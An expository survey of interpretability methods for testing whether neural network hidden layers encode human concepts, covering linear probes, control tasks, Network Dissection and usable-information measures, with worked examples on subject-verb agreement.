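# Testing whether a neural network's hidden layers encode human-defined abstractions

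## What it means for a hidden layer to carry a human abstraction

Testing a neural network for human abstractions means checking whether the numbers inside it vary with categories that people can name, such as a plural subject, a king in danger on a chessboard, or a mammal. This is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training produces a network's intermediate steps, which appear to researchers as long lists of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have built many tests for human categories in those lists, and two tests can give conflicting results for the same network because they evaluate different claims.

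### Layers and activations

A network computes its output in stages, its layers. In the simplest design, as Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets it out, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of learned weights W, adds learned offsets b, and applies a simple function σ, most commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For an input x, the first two layers compute

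h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂).

A neural network's hidden layers are the layers between its input and output. For each input, a hidden layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called its activation and written h.

Most language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. Take the text "the keys to the cabinet", after which a competent model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The model splits the text into tokens, here one per word, and looks up a stored starting vector for each. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook that uses this very sentence, describe a column of blocks above every token, from 12 to 96 or more of them. An attention step in each block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step then transforms the vector where it stands. Both steps add their result to what is already there:

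h(layer n) = h(layer n−1) + attention output + feedforward output.

GPT-2 Small, an early model with 12 layers, therefore produces 60 activations for these five words, each a list of 768 numbers. The 12 activations at "cabinet" matter most, because the model predicts the next word from the last of them. But the computation at "cabinet" starts from the stored vector for a singular noun. To predict "are", the model has to carry forward the information that "keys", three words earlier, is plural.

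Researchers have used such sentences for a decade for this reason. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), which tested an older type of network, calls "cabinet" an attractor, meaning a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number and does not determine the verb's form. A network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "is".

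### Concepts, abstractions and how people specify them

A concept is a property of inputs that people can name and label, such as "contains a dog". An abstraction is a concept that groups many different cases and should hold when the context changes. For example, "the subject is plural" covers "keys", "children" and "the ideas that nobody liked", which share neither an ending nor a position in the sentence. The difference is one of degree, but showing that a layer encodes an abstraction takes more evidence, because something in the activations has to mark all these cases alike. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. A test that starts from a human label will miss concepts that people have not named.

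Before any test, the abstraction has to be put into a form that a computer can check. The most common form is a set of labelled examples, such as pictures with and without aeroplanes. Räz (2023) points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that examples give only part of a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and do not give its meaning. A network may respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars rather than to planes, and if every plane in the examples is such a tube, the examples cannot show which of the two it responds to. More varied examples reduce this ambiguity but do not eliminate it.

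A hierarchy adds relations between concepts. WordNet, a database of English words, links each noun to more general ones, from "dog" up through "carnivore" and "mammal" to "animal". A researcher can then test whether "dog" lies closer to "cat" than to "truck" inside the network, which pictures of dogs alone can't show. But the hierarchy reflects its compilers' choices. WordNet groups animals largely by biology, and a person thinking about pets would group them differently.

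The third option is a rule or simulator that computes the true value for any input. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes the best-known case, Othello-GPT, which learned to continue transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts contain only moves, but the rules determine the colour of every square after each move, so a short program can compute the correct board for comparison. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick generated drawings from a chosen shape, layout and line style, so each drawing came with its correct description. Rules remove labelling errors and let the researcher break up accidental correlations, but they are available for only some abstractions. A small grammar can generate any number of sentences with plural subjects, but nobody has a program that computes whether a remark is polite.

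### Decodable, organised, used

The statement "this layer encodes plural subjects" can mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that the abstraction can be decoded from the activations, that its structure in the activations matches how people organise it, or that the network uses it.

The weakest claim is that the abstraction can be decoded from the layer's activations. This holds if some procedure can use them to tell, for example, plural subjects from singular ones. The procedure is usually a probe, a small model trained on the activations while the network stays frozen. Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers. In sentences like "the keys to the cabinet", a plural subject gives (1, 0) and a singular one (−1, 0). In sentences with a relative clause, like "the keys that the guard lost", a plural subject gives (0, 1) and a singular one (0, −1). A probe that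 checks the sign of their sum is always right, even though the network has two unrelated markers for what a person treats as one idea. A probe trained only on the first kind of sentence would fail on the second, because it would use only the first number, which is always zero there.

Real networks show milder versions of the problem. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, a 2026 paper, reports a small pilot on subject-verb agreement in a two-layer transformer. One probe read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar sentences. Another probe, for the number of attractors in the sentence, had some success on familiar sentences. On unfamiliar ones its R² fell to −12.3 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average), so what it had found was not an abstraction.

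Now suppose that every plural subject shifts the activation above "cabinet" in the same way, whatever the sentence. The abstraction is then decodable and organised as people organise it, but the network may still not use it there. Later layers could read the subject's number from the column above "keys" instead, in which case the network would still produce "are" after a researcher deleted the copy above "cabinet". Only an edit, a deliberate change to the activations during a run, can show whether the network uses that copy.

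A network can also use a human abstraction without organising it the way people do. English speakers treat "plural" as one property whether it governs a verb or a pronoun. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) searched GPT-2 Small for the parts that compute whether a subject is singular or plural, and for the parts that compute the same thing for a referent, the noun a pronoun stands for. The two sets of parts were in the same block but hardly overlapped.

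Sometimes all three claims hold. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced subject-verb agreement through Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. One attention head in layer 13 adds a signal to the last token's activation that separates singular subjects from plural ones. A neuron in the same layer's feedforward step responds to this signal, taking positive values for plural subjects, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative values for singular ones, which promotes "is" and "has". English and Spanish share the signal. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English to the model's activations on Spanish sentences, the model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it did the reverse. Predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same. They found similar heads in two other Gemma models, though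 in one of these the Spanish switch was complete only for plural subjects. Two related languages and one family of models are too few to establish a general rule, but the case shows what full evidence looks like. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar chain in Pythia-70m, a far smaller model, from a feature that marks plural subject nouns to a later one that helps to select plural verbs.

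### The assumption that concepts are directions

Many tests look for a concept as a direction in activation space, where each activation is a point with one coordinate per neuron. Single neurons would be simpler to study, but many respond to several unrelated things. Räz, for example, mentions neurons that react to both cats and cars.

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. If φ is the direction for "plural subject" and h is the activation, the score φ·h measures how strongly h expresses the concept. This score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and adding a multiple of φ to h changes it. For example, let φ be (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation above "cabinet" start at (−1, −0.5). The score is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −1, which indicates a singular subject. If an attention head then adds 3φ, or (1.8, 2.4), the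 activation becomes (0.8, 1.9) and the score becomes 0.48 + 1.52 = 2, which indicates a plural subject.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every activation is approximately a sum of such directions and every concept has one, from a weak version, in which only some concepts have one. The evidence favours the weak version. Grammatical number is one of the better examples of a concept with a direction. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined subject-verb agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small to a model with 32 billion parameters, and found that reflecting activations across a single axis could produce verbs of the wrong number. Barez and colleagues' evidence against the strong version is that some features interact non-linearly and some are spread over several interacting subspaces.

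In a simple non-linear encoding, plural subjects could give activations of either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and singular subjects either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The product of the two numbers is then 1 for plural and −1 for singular. But no straight line separates the plural points from the singular ones, and both groups average (0, 0). A linear probe would classify at most 75% of these four points correctly, and comparing the averages would show no difference. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a biological example, the retina, whose output contains the identity of a seen object in a form that no weighted sum can extract until the brain has processed it further. When a linear test fails, the concept may therefore be absent, or it may be encoded in another format.

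### When an activation counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation of the input. By that definition, every hidden layer trivially represents its input, and philosophers have asked for stricter criteria. Baker and colleagues sort the competing notions into three levels: an internal state can carry information about something, carry it in a form the system could use, or affect what the system does. On the first level, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though nothing in the tree uses that information.

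Information has an exact measure. For a property Z, such as the subject's number, and an activation h,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. If half of all subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. An activation that always settles the question carries the whole bit. One that permits a correct guess nine times in ten, with the errors spread evenly, carries 0.53 bits.

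*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for representing a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding illustrates the second criterion with "The man with the children … at us", where a language model correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it does so because it represents the nouns' grammatical number, then reducing the information about number should make the two verbs about equally probable. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks because theories of representation specify them differently.

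The third criterion addresses an old puzzle, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) restates from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state occurs for dogs and also for horses in poor light, why does it represent dogs, with occasional errors, rather than correctly represent "dogs or horses in poor light"? Correlation alone can't settle this, because the state correlates perfectly with the longer description. One reply is that what a state represents depends on its function and on how later parts of the system use it. In the cabinet sentence, if later layers use an activation as the subject's number to determine the verb's form, then an activation that takes on the number of "cabinet" is an error, not a correct representation of the nearest noun's number.

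Yetman accepts most of this but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. He proposes four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient: a state carries information about a feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman replies that success and failure also depend on what the system does with a representation. A driver whose map of Toronto is accurate only for the highways will still do well on the highways, while a driver who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. This objection counts against making misrepresentation part of a definition, but testing for it is still useful. When a model writes "the keys to the cabinet is", one wants to know whether a layer encoded the wrong grammatical number or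 later layers mishandled the right one.

Harding and Yetman also differ over scope. Harding ties a representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman wants it to explain behaviour across all the tasks the feature is relevant to, as a city map works for any route. Yetman's requirement seems to fit abstractions better, since a marker of plurality that the network used for verbs but never for pronouns would be narrower than the human idea. It is also the condition on either list that comes closest to the claim about organisation. The information condition corresponds to decoding, and the conditions on use and causal role correspond to use by the network, but a system could meet those conditions with a patchwork of local markers. Freeborn argues that deep networks often work this way, with competence spread over locally reliable fragments that do not correspond to the natural variables of their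 subject.

### Lovering and Pavlick's unit tests

Lovering and Pavlick made an early attempt to turn such criteria into pass-or-fail checks. Their models and tools date from 2022 and earlier, so the results are dated, but the design is still instructive. They started from Fodor's account of concepts and borrowed the idea of a unit test, which in software engineering is a small check of one required behaviour. Their drawings combined three layouts, three shapes and two line styles into 18 classes with invented names. A "dax", for example, was a smooth, horizontal arrangement of ovals. They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained on large image collections, and attached linear classifiers to name the class and to detect each component.

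The first test, grounding, required the system to name drawings by the features that define the class. On ordinary data the models scored about 98%. When 99% of each class shared a colour in training and the test drawings broke that link, the pretrained models still scored 75%, where chance was 5.6%. The second test required a single detector for a component such as "vertical" to work on classes absent from its training. Detectors trained on one class per component scored about 75%, and more varied training raised the score. For the third test, modularity, Lovering and Pavlick erased one component and found that the others mostly stayed readable.

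All five models failed the fourth test, of causation. Erasing layout should have left the system unable to tell apart classes that differ only in layout, but its accuracy on layout stayed far above chance. Erasing more lowered accuracy on every component, including those that should have been unaffected. The detectors and the classifier that named the drawings therefore seem to have relied on different parts of the same activation. Even in this controlled setting, decoding an abstraction from a layer did not establish that the classifier used the decoded information.

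Lovering and Pavlick considered a more favorable explanation, that early layers hold the components and later layers combine them into a single symbol for "dax". The order in which concepts became readable across layers and the overall error rates were both consistent with this. On individual drawings, however, the component detectors and the class predictions mostly made different mistakes until the final layer, and Lovering and Pavlick judged the result inconclusive. They also warned that the failure might come from the eraser rather than the networks. The eraser removed only linear information, and the main results came from removing a single direction from the network's final output.

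## Reading an abstraction out with a probe

The detectors that Lovering and Pavlick attached to their image networks were probes, the usual tool for testing whether a concept is decodable. In the review *Probing Classifiers* (2022), Belinkov traces the method to about 2015, when researchers first used it to look for grammatical properties in stored word vectors.

### The procedure

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For horses, the steps were these:

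1. Choose positive and negative examples, in this case 150 images with a horse and 150 without.
2. Run every image through the frozen network and save the activation from one layer. They used a late layer, where image networks tend to encode whole objects.
3. Split the examples, with 50 of each class for training and 100 of each for testing.
4. Train the probe to predict from the training activations whether an image contains a horse.
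5. Measure the probe's accuracy on the test images. Over all the concepts the average was about 83%, where guessing would score 50%.

Many researchers also set aside a third group of examples, the validation set, to choose settings such as the size of the training steps. This lets them save the test set for the final evaluation.

Some inputs produce many activations at one layer, which the researcher has to reduce to a single vector. For a sentence, the usual choices are the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. Averaging can remove the information the probe is meant to detect. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models that answer questions about images encode which way a pedestrian is walking. Averaging over the whole image discards the position of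 everything in it, so they also averaged the left and right parts separately and joined the two vectors. If a probe fails on the plain average, the information may still be present in the arrangement of the image's parts.

### Two ways to find the direction

A logistic regression probe has one weight for each number in the activation, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. It computes the probability that the concept is present as

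p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

In this formula σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to lower the cross-entropy loss over the n training examples,

L = −(1/n) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ],

where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. A positive example adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most. After training, researchers take w as the concept direction. In work on images they call it a concept activation vector, or CAV.

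The difference of class means needs no training. With μ₊ as the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ as that of the negative ones, the direction and threshold are

w = μ₊ − μ₋ and t = ½(μ₊ + μ₋)·w,

and the probe predicts the concept wherever w·h is greater than t.

The two methods can give different directions for the same data. Suppose that activations consist of two numbers, and that a plural subject contributes (1, 0) and a singular one (−1, 0). The length of the sentence also has an effect: short sentences add (−2, −2), long ones add (2, 2), and medium ones add nothing. Six sentences then give these activations and scores:

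| Subject | Length | Activation | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | short | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| plural | medium | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| plural | long | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| singular | short | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |
| singular | medium | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| singular | long | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0) and the threshold is 0. This difference points in exactly the direction in which plurality moves the activation, but using it as a classifier mislabels two of the six sentences, the short plural one and the long singular one. Logistic regression without restrictions approaches the direction (1, −1), which classifies all six correctly but is 45 degrees away from the plurality direction.

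The probe subtracts the second number from the first because length changes both equally, so the subtraction cancels it. The second number contains no information about plurality, and the probe gives it weight only to remove the effect of length. This helps prediction but misleads anyone who takes w for the concept itself. Adding (1, −1) to the medium singular activation gives (0, −1), which is the activation of a plural subject in a shorter sentence, so the step changes length as well as plurality.

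Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the classifier's weights a filter and the difference of means a pattern. They compared both with the true direction, which they found by adding known features to images, such as a printed timestamp on pictures of skin lesions, and recording how the activations changed. The pattern was closer to the true direction in every convolutional layer of the image network VGG16, on three data sets. The filter, as expected, was better at separating the classes. They also showed that the filter depends on how the activations are scaled. If the concept's axis is stretched a thousandfold, the classifier's weight on that axis shrinks in proportion, so the filter turns towards the other axes. Rescaling each activation to the same spread before training reduces this problem.

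In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) correct the difference of means by multiplying it by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary around their class means. This gives the same direction as an older method called linear discriminant analysis. With unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, it is also the direction that logistic regression finds. In the example, with a little random noise added to the points, the corrected direction is close to (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark use the corrected direction to classify data like the training data, and the plain difference to estimate the concept's direction.

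Logistic regression sometimes estimates the direction better than the plain difference of means. If we remove the short plural sentence and the long singular one, length and plurality go together. The means become (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and their difference, (4, 2), tilts towards length. Logistic regression on the remaining four points approaches the true direction, (1, 0). An average includes everything that tends to accompany the concept, and a few counterexamples hardly change it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw the same in ResNet50, where the difference of means did well with few examples but did not become more accurate with more. They recommend it when examples are scarce and logistic regression when they are plentiful.

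### More dimensions than examples

For all 148 concepts, the logistic probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues classified every training image correctly. This was almost bound to happen. A linear probe on activations of d numbers has d weights and an offset, and to fit n examples perfectly it is enough to solve the n equations

w·h + b = 1 for each positive example, w·h + b = −1 for each negative one.

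When there are at least as many unknowns as equations, a solution exists for any set of labels, unless the activations are arranged in an exceptional way. In a plane, for instance, a straight line can separate the classes however three points are labelled, as long as the points do not all lie on one line. A fourth point can make this impossible, as in the earlier example of a non-linear encoding. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had 100 training images per concept and activations with far more numbers than that, so their probes would have fitted even random labels.

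Accuracy on the training data is therefore uninformative here. The direction is also poorly determined, because many directions separate the examples perfectly and the one found depends on the training algorithm. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Adam, another common algorithm, produces noticeably different weights. The loss also has no minimum. In the six-sentence example, the weights (1, −1) give every correct answer a probability of 0.73, (2, −2) give it 0.88, and the weights can keep growing without limit. For this reason, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues scale w to length 1 and interpret only its direction.

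One remedy is to penalize large weights in the loss, and another is to give the probe fewer weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues added up each feature's values over all positions in the image, so that a wheel counted the same on the left as on the right. The probe then had a small fraction of its former weights, and its average test accuracy rose from 83% to 85%.

### Choosing the examples

A probe can use anything that distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones, so the cleanest design is a set of matched pairs that differ only in the concept. Theodoridis and colleagues made such pairs with the driving simulator CARLA, rendering the same street with and without a pedestrian. They made 500 images per class at each of several distances, from 5 to 50 metres. Probes detected whether a pedestrian was present almost perfectly from the middle-to-late layers of the models' image-processing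 part onwards. None of the models had a separate direction for whether the pedestrian faced left or right. Because the images were otherwise identical, the scenery cannot explain either result.

Matched pairs also keep the classes balanced. If only one image in ten contains a horse, a probe that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), avoided this in their study of chess programs by discarding surplus positions from the larger class. Where the number of classes differs between concepts, a correction makes accuracies comparable:

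corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

After correcting for chance, an accuracy of 80% becomes 60% for a question with two answers and 75% for one with five, such as how many pedestrians are ahead.

A random split leaves the same contexts in the training and test sets, so a probe can pass by relying on features of those contexts. Theodoridis and colleagues trained most of their probes on images from eight simulated towns, validated them on a ninth, and tested them on a tenth. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues changed the context by replacing the backgrounds of their test images with random ones. The accuracy of their logistic probes fell from 83% to 55%, so the probes had relied mostly on features outside the objects.

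Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and tested them on other topics. A probe trained only on these sentences may detect whether two names belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, rather than whether the statement is true. Adding negated sentences separates the two, because "Paris is not in France" is false even though the names belong together. Probes trained on both kinds of sentence did better on unfamiliar data. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Few features other than truth could link such different subjects, though Marks and Tegmark note that their data would also fit a feature for whether a statement is commonly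 believed.

### Other kinds of probe

For a concept that comes in degrees, such as a chess player's advantage in material, a regression probe predicts a number, ŷ = w·h + b, and training reduces the squared error. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes such probes for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, along with logistic probes for yes-or-no concepts. A penalty pushed most of the weights towards zero, and its strength was chosen using validation positions. For comparison, probes were also trained on the raw board instead of the activations. This comparison is important for a concept like material, which can be computed as a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, without any hidden layer.

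A non-linear probe is a small network with hidden layers. Researchers choose one when they suspect the concept is present but does not lie along a direction. Pálsson and Björnsson constructed such a case by training a network to compress a description of a chessboard from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it. The network rebuilt the description with 99.7% accuracy, so the 32 numbers had to contain whether White still had a queen. But as training went on, a linear probe became worse at reading this from the 32 numbers, while a probe with two hidden layers followed the true trend more closely.

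The drawback of a flexible probe is that it may compute the concept itself. Belinkov cites an early warning that complex probes may infer features that the network does not use. Complex probes also need more data, and Pálsson and Björnsson used a million positions for all their probes. A sensible check is to run a linear probe and a flexible one on the same layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which looks for a signal of truth in models answering medical questions, compares a logistic probe with one that has 128 hidden units. If the larger probe does substantially better, a single direction does not capture the whole signal.

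If a researcher has segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object in an image, a probe can learn to predict whether the object is present at each position in the layer's grid. This discourages the probe from using the background. On ordinary test images, the mask-trained probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues were much less accurate than the logistic ones (63% against 83%), but on images with swapped backgrounds they were slightly more accurate (59% against 55%). For "car", the logistic probe responded to roads and buildings as well as cars, while the mask-trained probe responded to shiny metal, which is part of a car but not the concept itself. The method also requires masks, and it can't be applied to properties of a whole image, such as being in black and white.

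### Testing single neurons

Network Dissection uses masks without training anything. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit in a layer, meaning a neuron repeated across all positions in the image, they found the threshold that its value exceeds only 0.5% of the time. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image and kept the regions above the threshold, M. Then they compared M with the concept's mask L over the whole collection:

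IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|.

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit highlights 300 pixels, lamps cover 500, and 200 pixels are in both groups, the union has 600 pixels and the IoU is 200/600, or about 0.33. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of a concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

To test whether single units are worth examining, they also applied a random rotation to the 256 numbers at each position in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. A rotation loses no information, and a linear probe could do equally well afterwards with rotated weights. But the number of different concepts that single units detected fell by 80%, so in that network individual neurons matched human concepts far more often than arbitrary directions did.

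Most of the matches were loose, however. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even the best examples in the original paper reached an IoU of only 30%. Only a small fraction of units passed 4%, and about three quarters of the concepts matched no unit at all. When Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels for units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. *CoSy* (2024), a later work on describing neurons, adds that Network Dissection can find only concepts on its fixed list and assigns one to each neuron. The method is useful for surveying a layer for many concepts at once, but a low score is weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept, because the concept may be spread over many neurons.

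### A test for ambition and envy

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, applied linear probes to four concepts much harder to define than "horse": ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They tested seven open language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

To create their examples, Abdelwahab and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o use 30,000 short passages from old books as templates, writing two new texts for each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. After checking that GPT-4o's labels agreed with human ones on more than 90% of at least 360 texts, they used it to relabel every text and kept only pairs whose two texts received different labels. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept, of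 which they used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, probes on the last token's activation detected ambition with 81% accuracy after the first layer, 91% after layer 15 and 92% after the last. These probes had 4,096 weights each. When Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations to 80 numbers, accuracy was still 80% at layer 15 and 88% at the last layer.

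They also trained a probe on the average of the tokens' starting vectors, before any layer had added context, and it was 87% accurate. The pairs shared a sentence structure but not their vocabulary, so the probe could evidently get much of its accuracy from words such as "aim" and "million". The 91% at layer 15 is therefore better compared with 87% than with the 50% expected from guessing.

Longer texts gave better evidence that the model's own computation matters. For each concept, Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model write 50 stories of 32 sentences, in which the concept appeared only in the two sentences that linked the paragraphs. They applied the trained probes after every word. Averaged over the stories, the last-token probe's output for ambition rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it elsewhere. A probe on the running average of all activations so far did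 not follow these changes, because the many unrelated words diluted the few relevant ones. A language model wrote the training texts, test texts and stories, so the accuracy of these probes on human writing is still unknown.

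## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

If a probe detects ambition with 91% accuracy, that suggests the layer encodes ambition, but there are other possible explanations. The probe may have learned the task from its own training labels. The network's training may have contributed nothing, in which case a probe on a network with random weights would score as well. Or the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with ambition. Each explanation can be checked separately, but none of these checks can establish that the network uses what the probe finds. Testing that requires editing the layer's activations and seeing whether the network's output changes.

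### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined the first explanation on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that add context to a vector for each word. Their probes predicted every word's part of speech from its activation, choosing among 45 tags such as "plural noun". Hewitt and Liang then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, built in two steps:

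1. Draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary. "Keys" might get "adverb", and "cabinet" might get "past-tense verb".
2. Relabel the whole text with these tags, so that "keys" counts as an adverb wherever it appears.

The random tags follow no pattern in the language, so ELMo cannot have learned them. A probe can get them right only by memorising the tag of each word separately. The control-task gap, which Hewitt and Liang call "selectivity", compares the two scores:

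gap = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

The control measures memorisation only because each word keeps the same tag every time it appears. If each occurrence got a new random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on the real tags mean little, since it could learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang also had probes find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "the" depends on "keys" in "the keys". In the control version, each word was randomly assigned a rule to always choose itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. The probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on these rules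 (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's informal account of the work, explains the danger with a toy language. Grammarians divide its words into three classes, but the network's activations distinguish only two. If the activations also identify each word, a probe can memorise which words belong to the third class, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the network encodes all three.

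Smaller probes reduce the problem. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the part-of-speech probe still scored 97.2%, and the gap widened to 16.6 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular precaution at the time, but it left the gap at 4.1 points. The larger probe also often mistakenly tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, which the linear probe seldom did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined separate signs of being plural and being a name into a distinction of its own.

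Researchers still use control tasks, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the same two steps. For other concepts, the researcher has to work out what a probe could memorise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, so they were evidently using more than the position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the margin averaged 0.284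 in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen 2.5 7B it was slightly smaller, at 0.263. For plural subjects, the equivalent control would give each subject noun a random label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes by the gap between their real and control scores therefore favours probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the gap was misleading. Its method, which prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The random tags depend only on which word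 is present, and activations do encode that, so a high score on them is not entirely due to the probe. A narrow gap shows only that a probe could have reached its score by memorising.

### If the information is already in the input

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the question itself. A network computes its activations h from the input x, and computation cannot add information about a property Z:

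I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; x).

If no two inputs produce identical activations, which is almost certain when activations are lists of real numbers, the input x can in principle be recovered from its activations h. The activations for a sentence therefore contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, whether or not anyone has trained the network. Hewitt compares this to photography, where nobody would say that a camera has learned to recognise objects because a classifier can recognise them in its pictures.

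On this view, "the probe learned the task" and "the layer encodes the concept" are not rival explanations, and a perfect probe would teach us about language rather than about the network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information. They do not define ease, but two other papers from the same year do.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer. Let V be the set of probes that we allow, for example all linear ones, and let f(z | h) be the probability that probe f assigns to the true label z. Then

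H_V(Z | h) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(z | h) that any f in V can reach,

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h),

where H_V(Z) is the corresponding minimum for probes that receive no input. I_V is the usable information. If V contains every possible function, it equals ordinary information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages, which contain all the information in the original text but almost none that a reader without the key can use.

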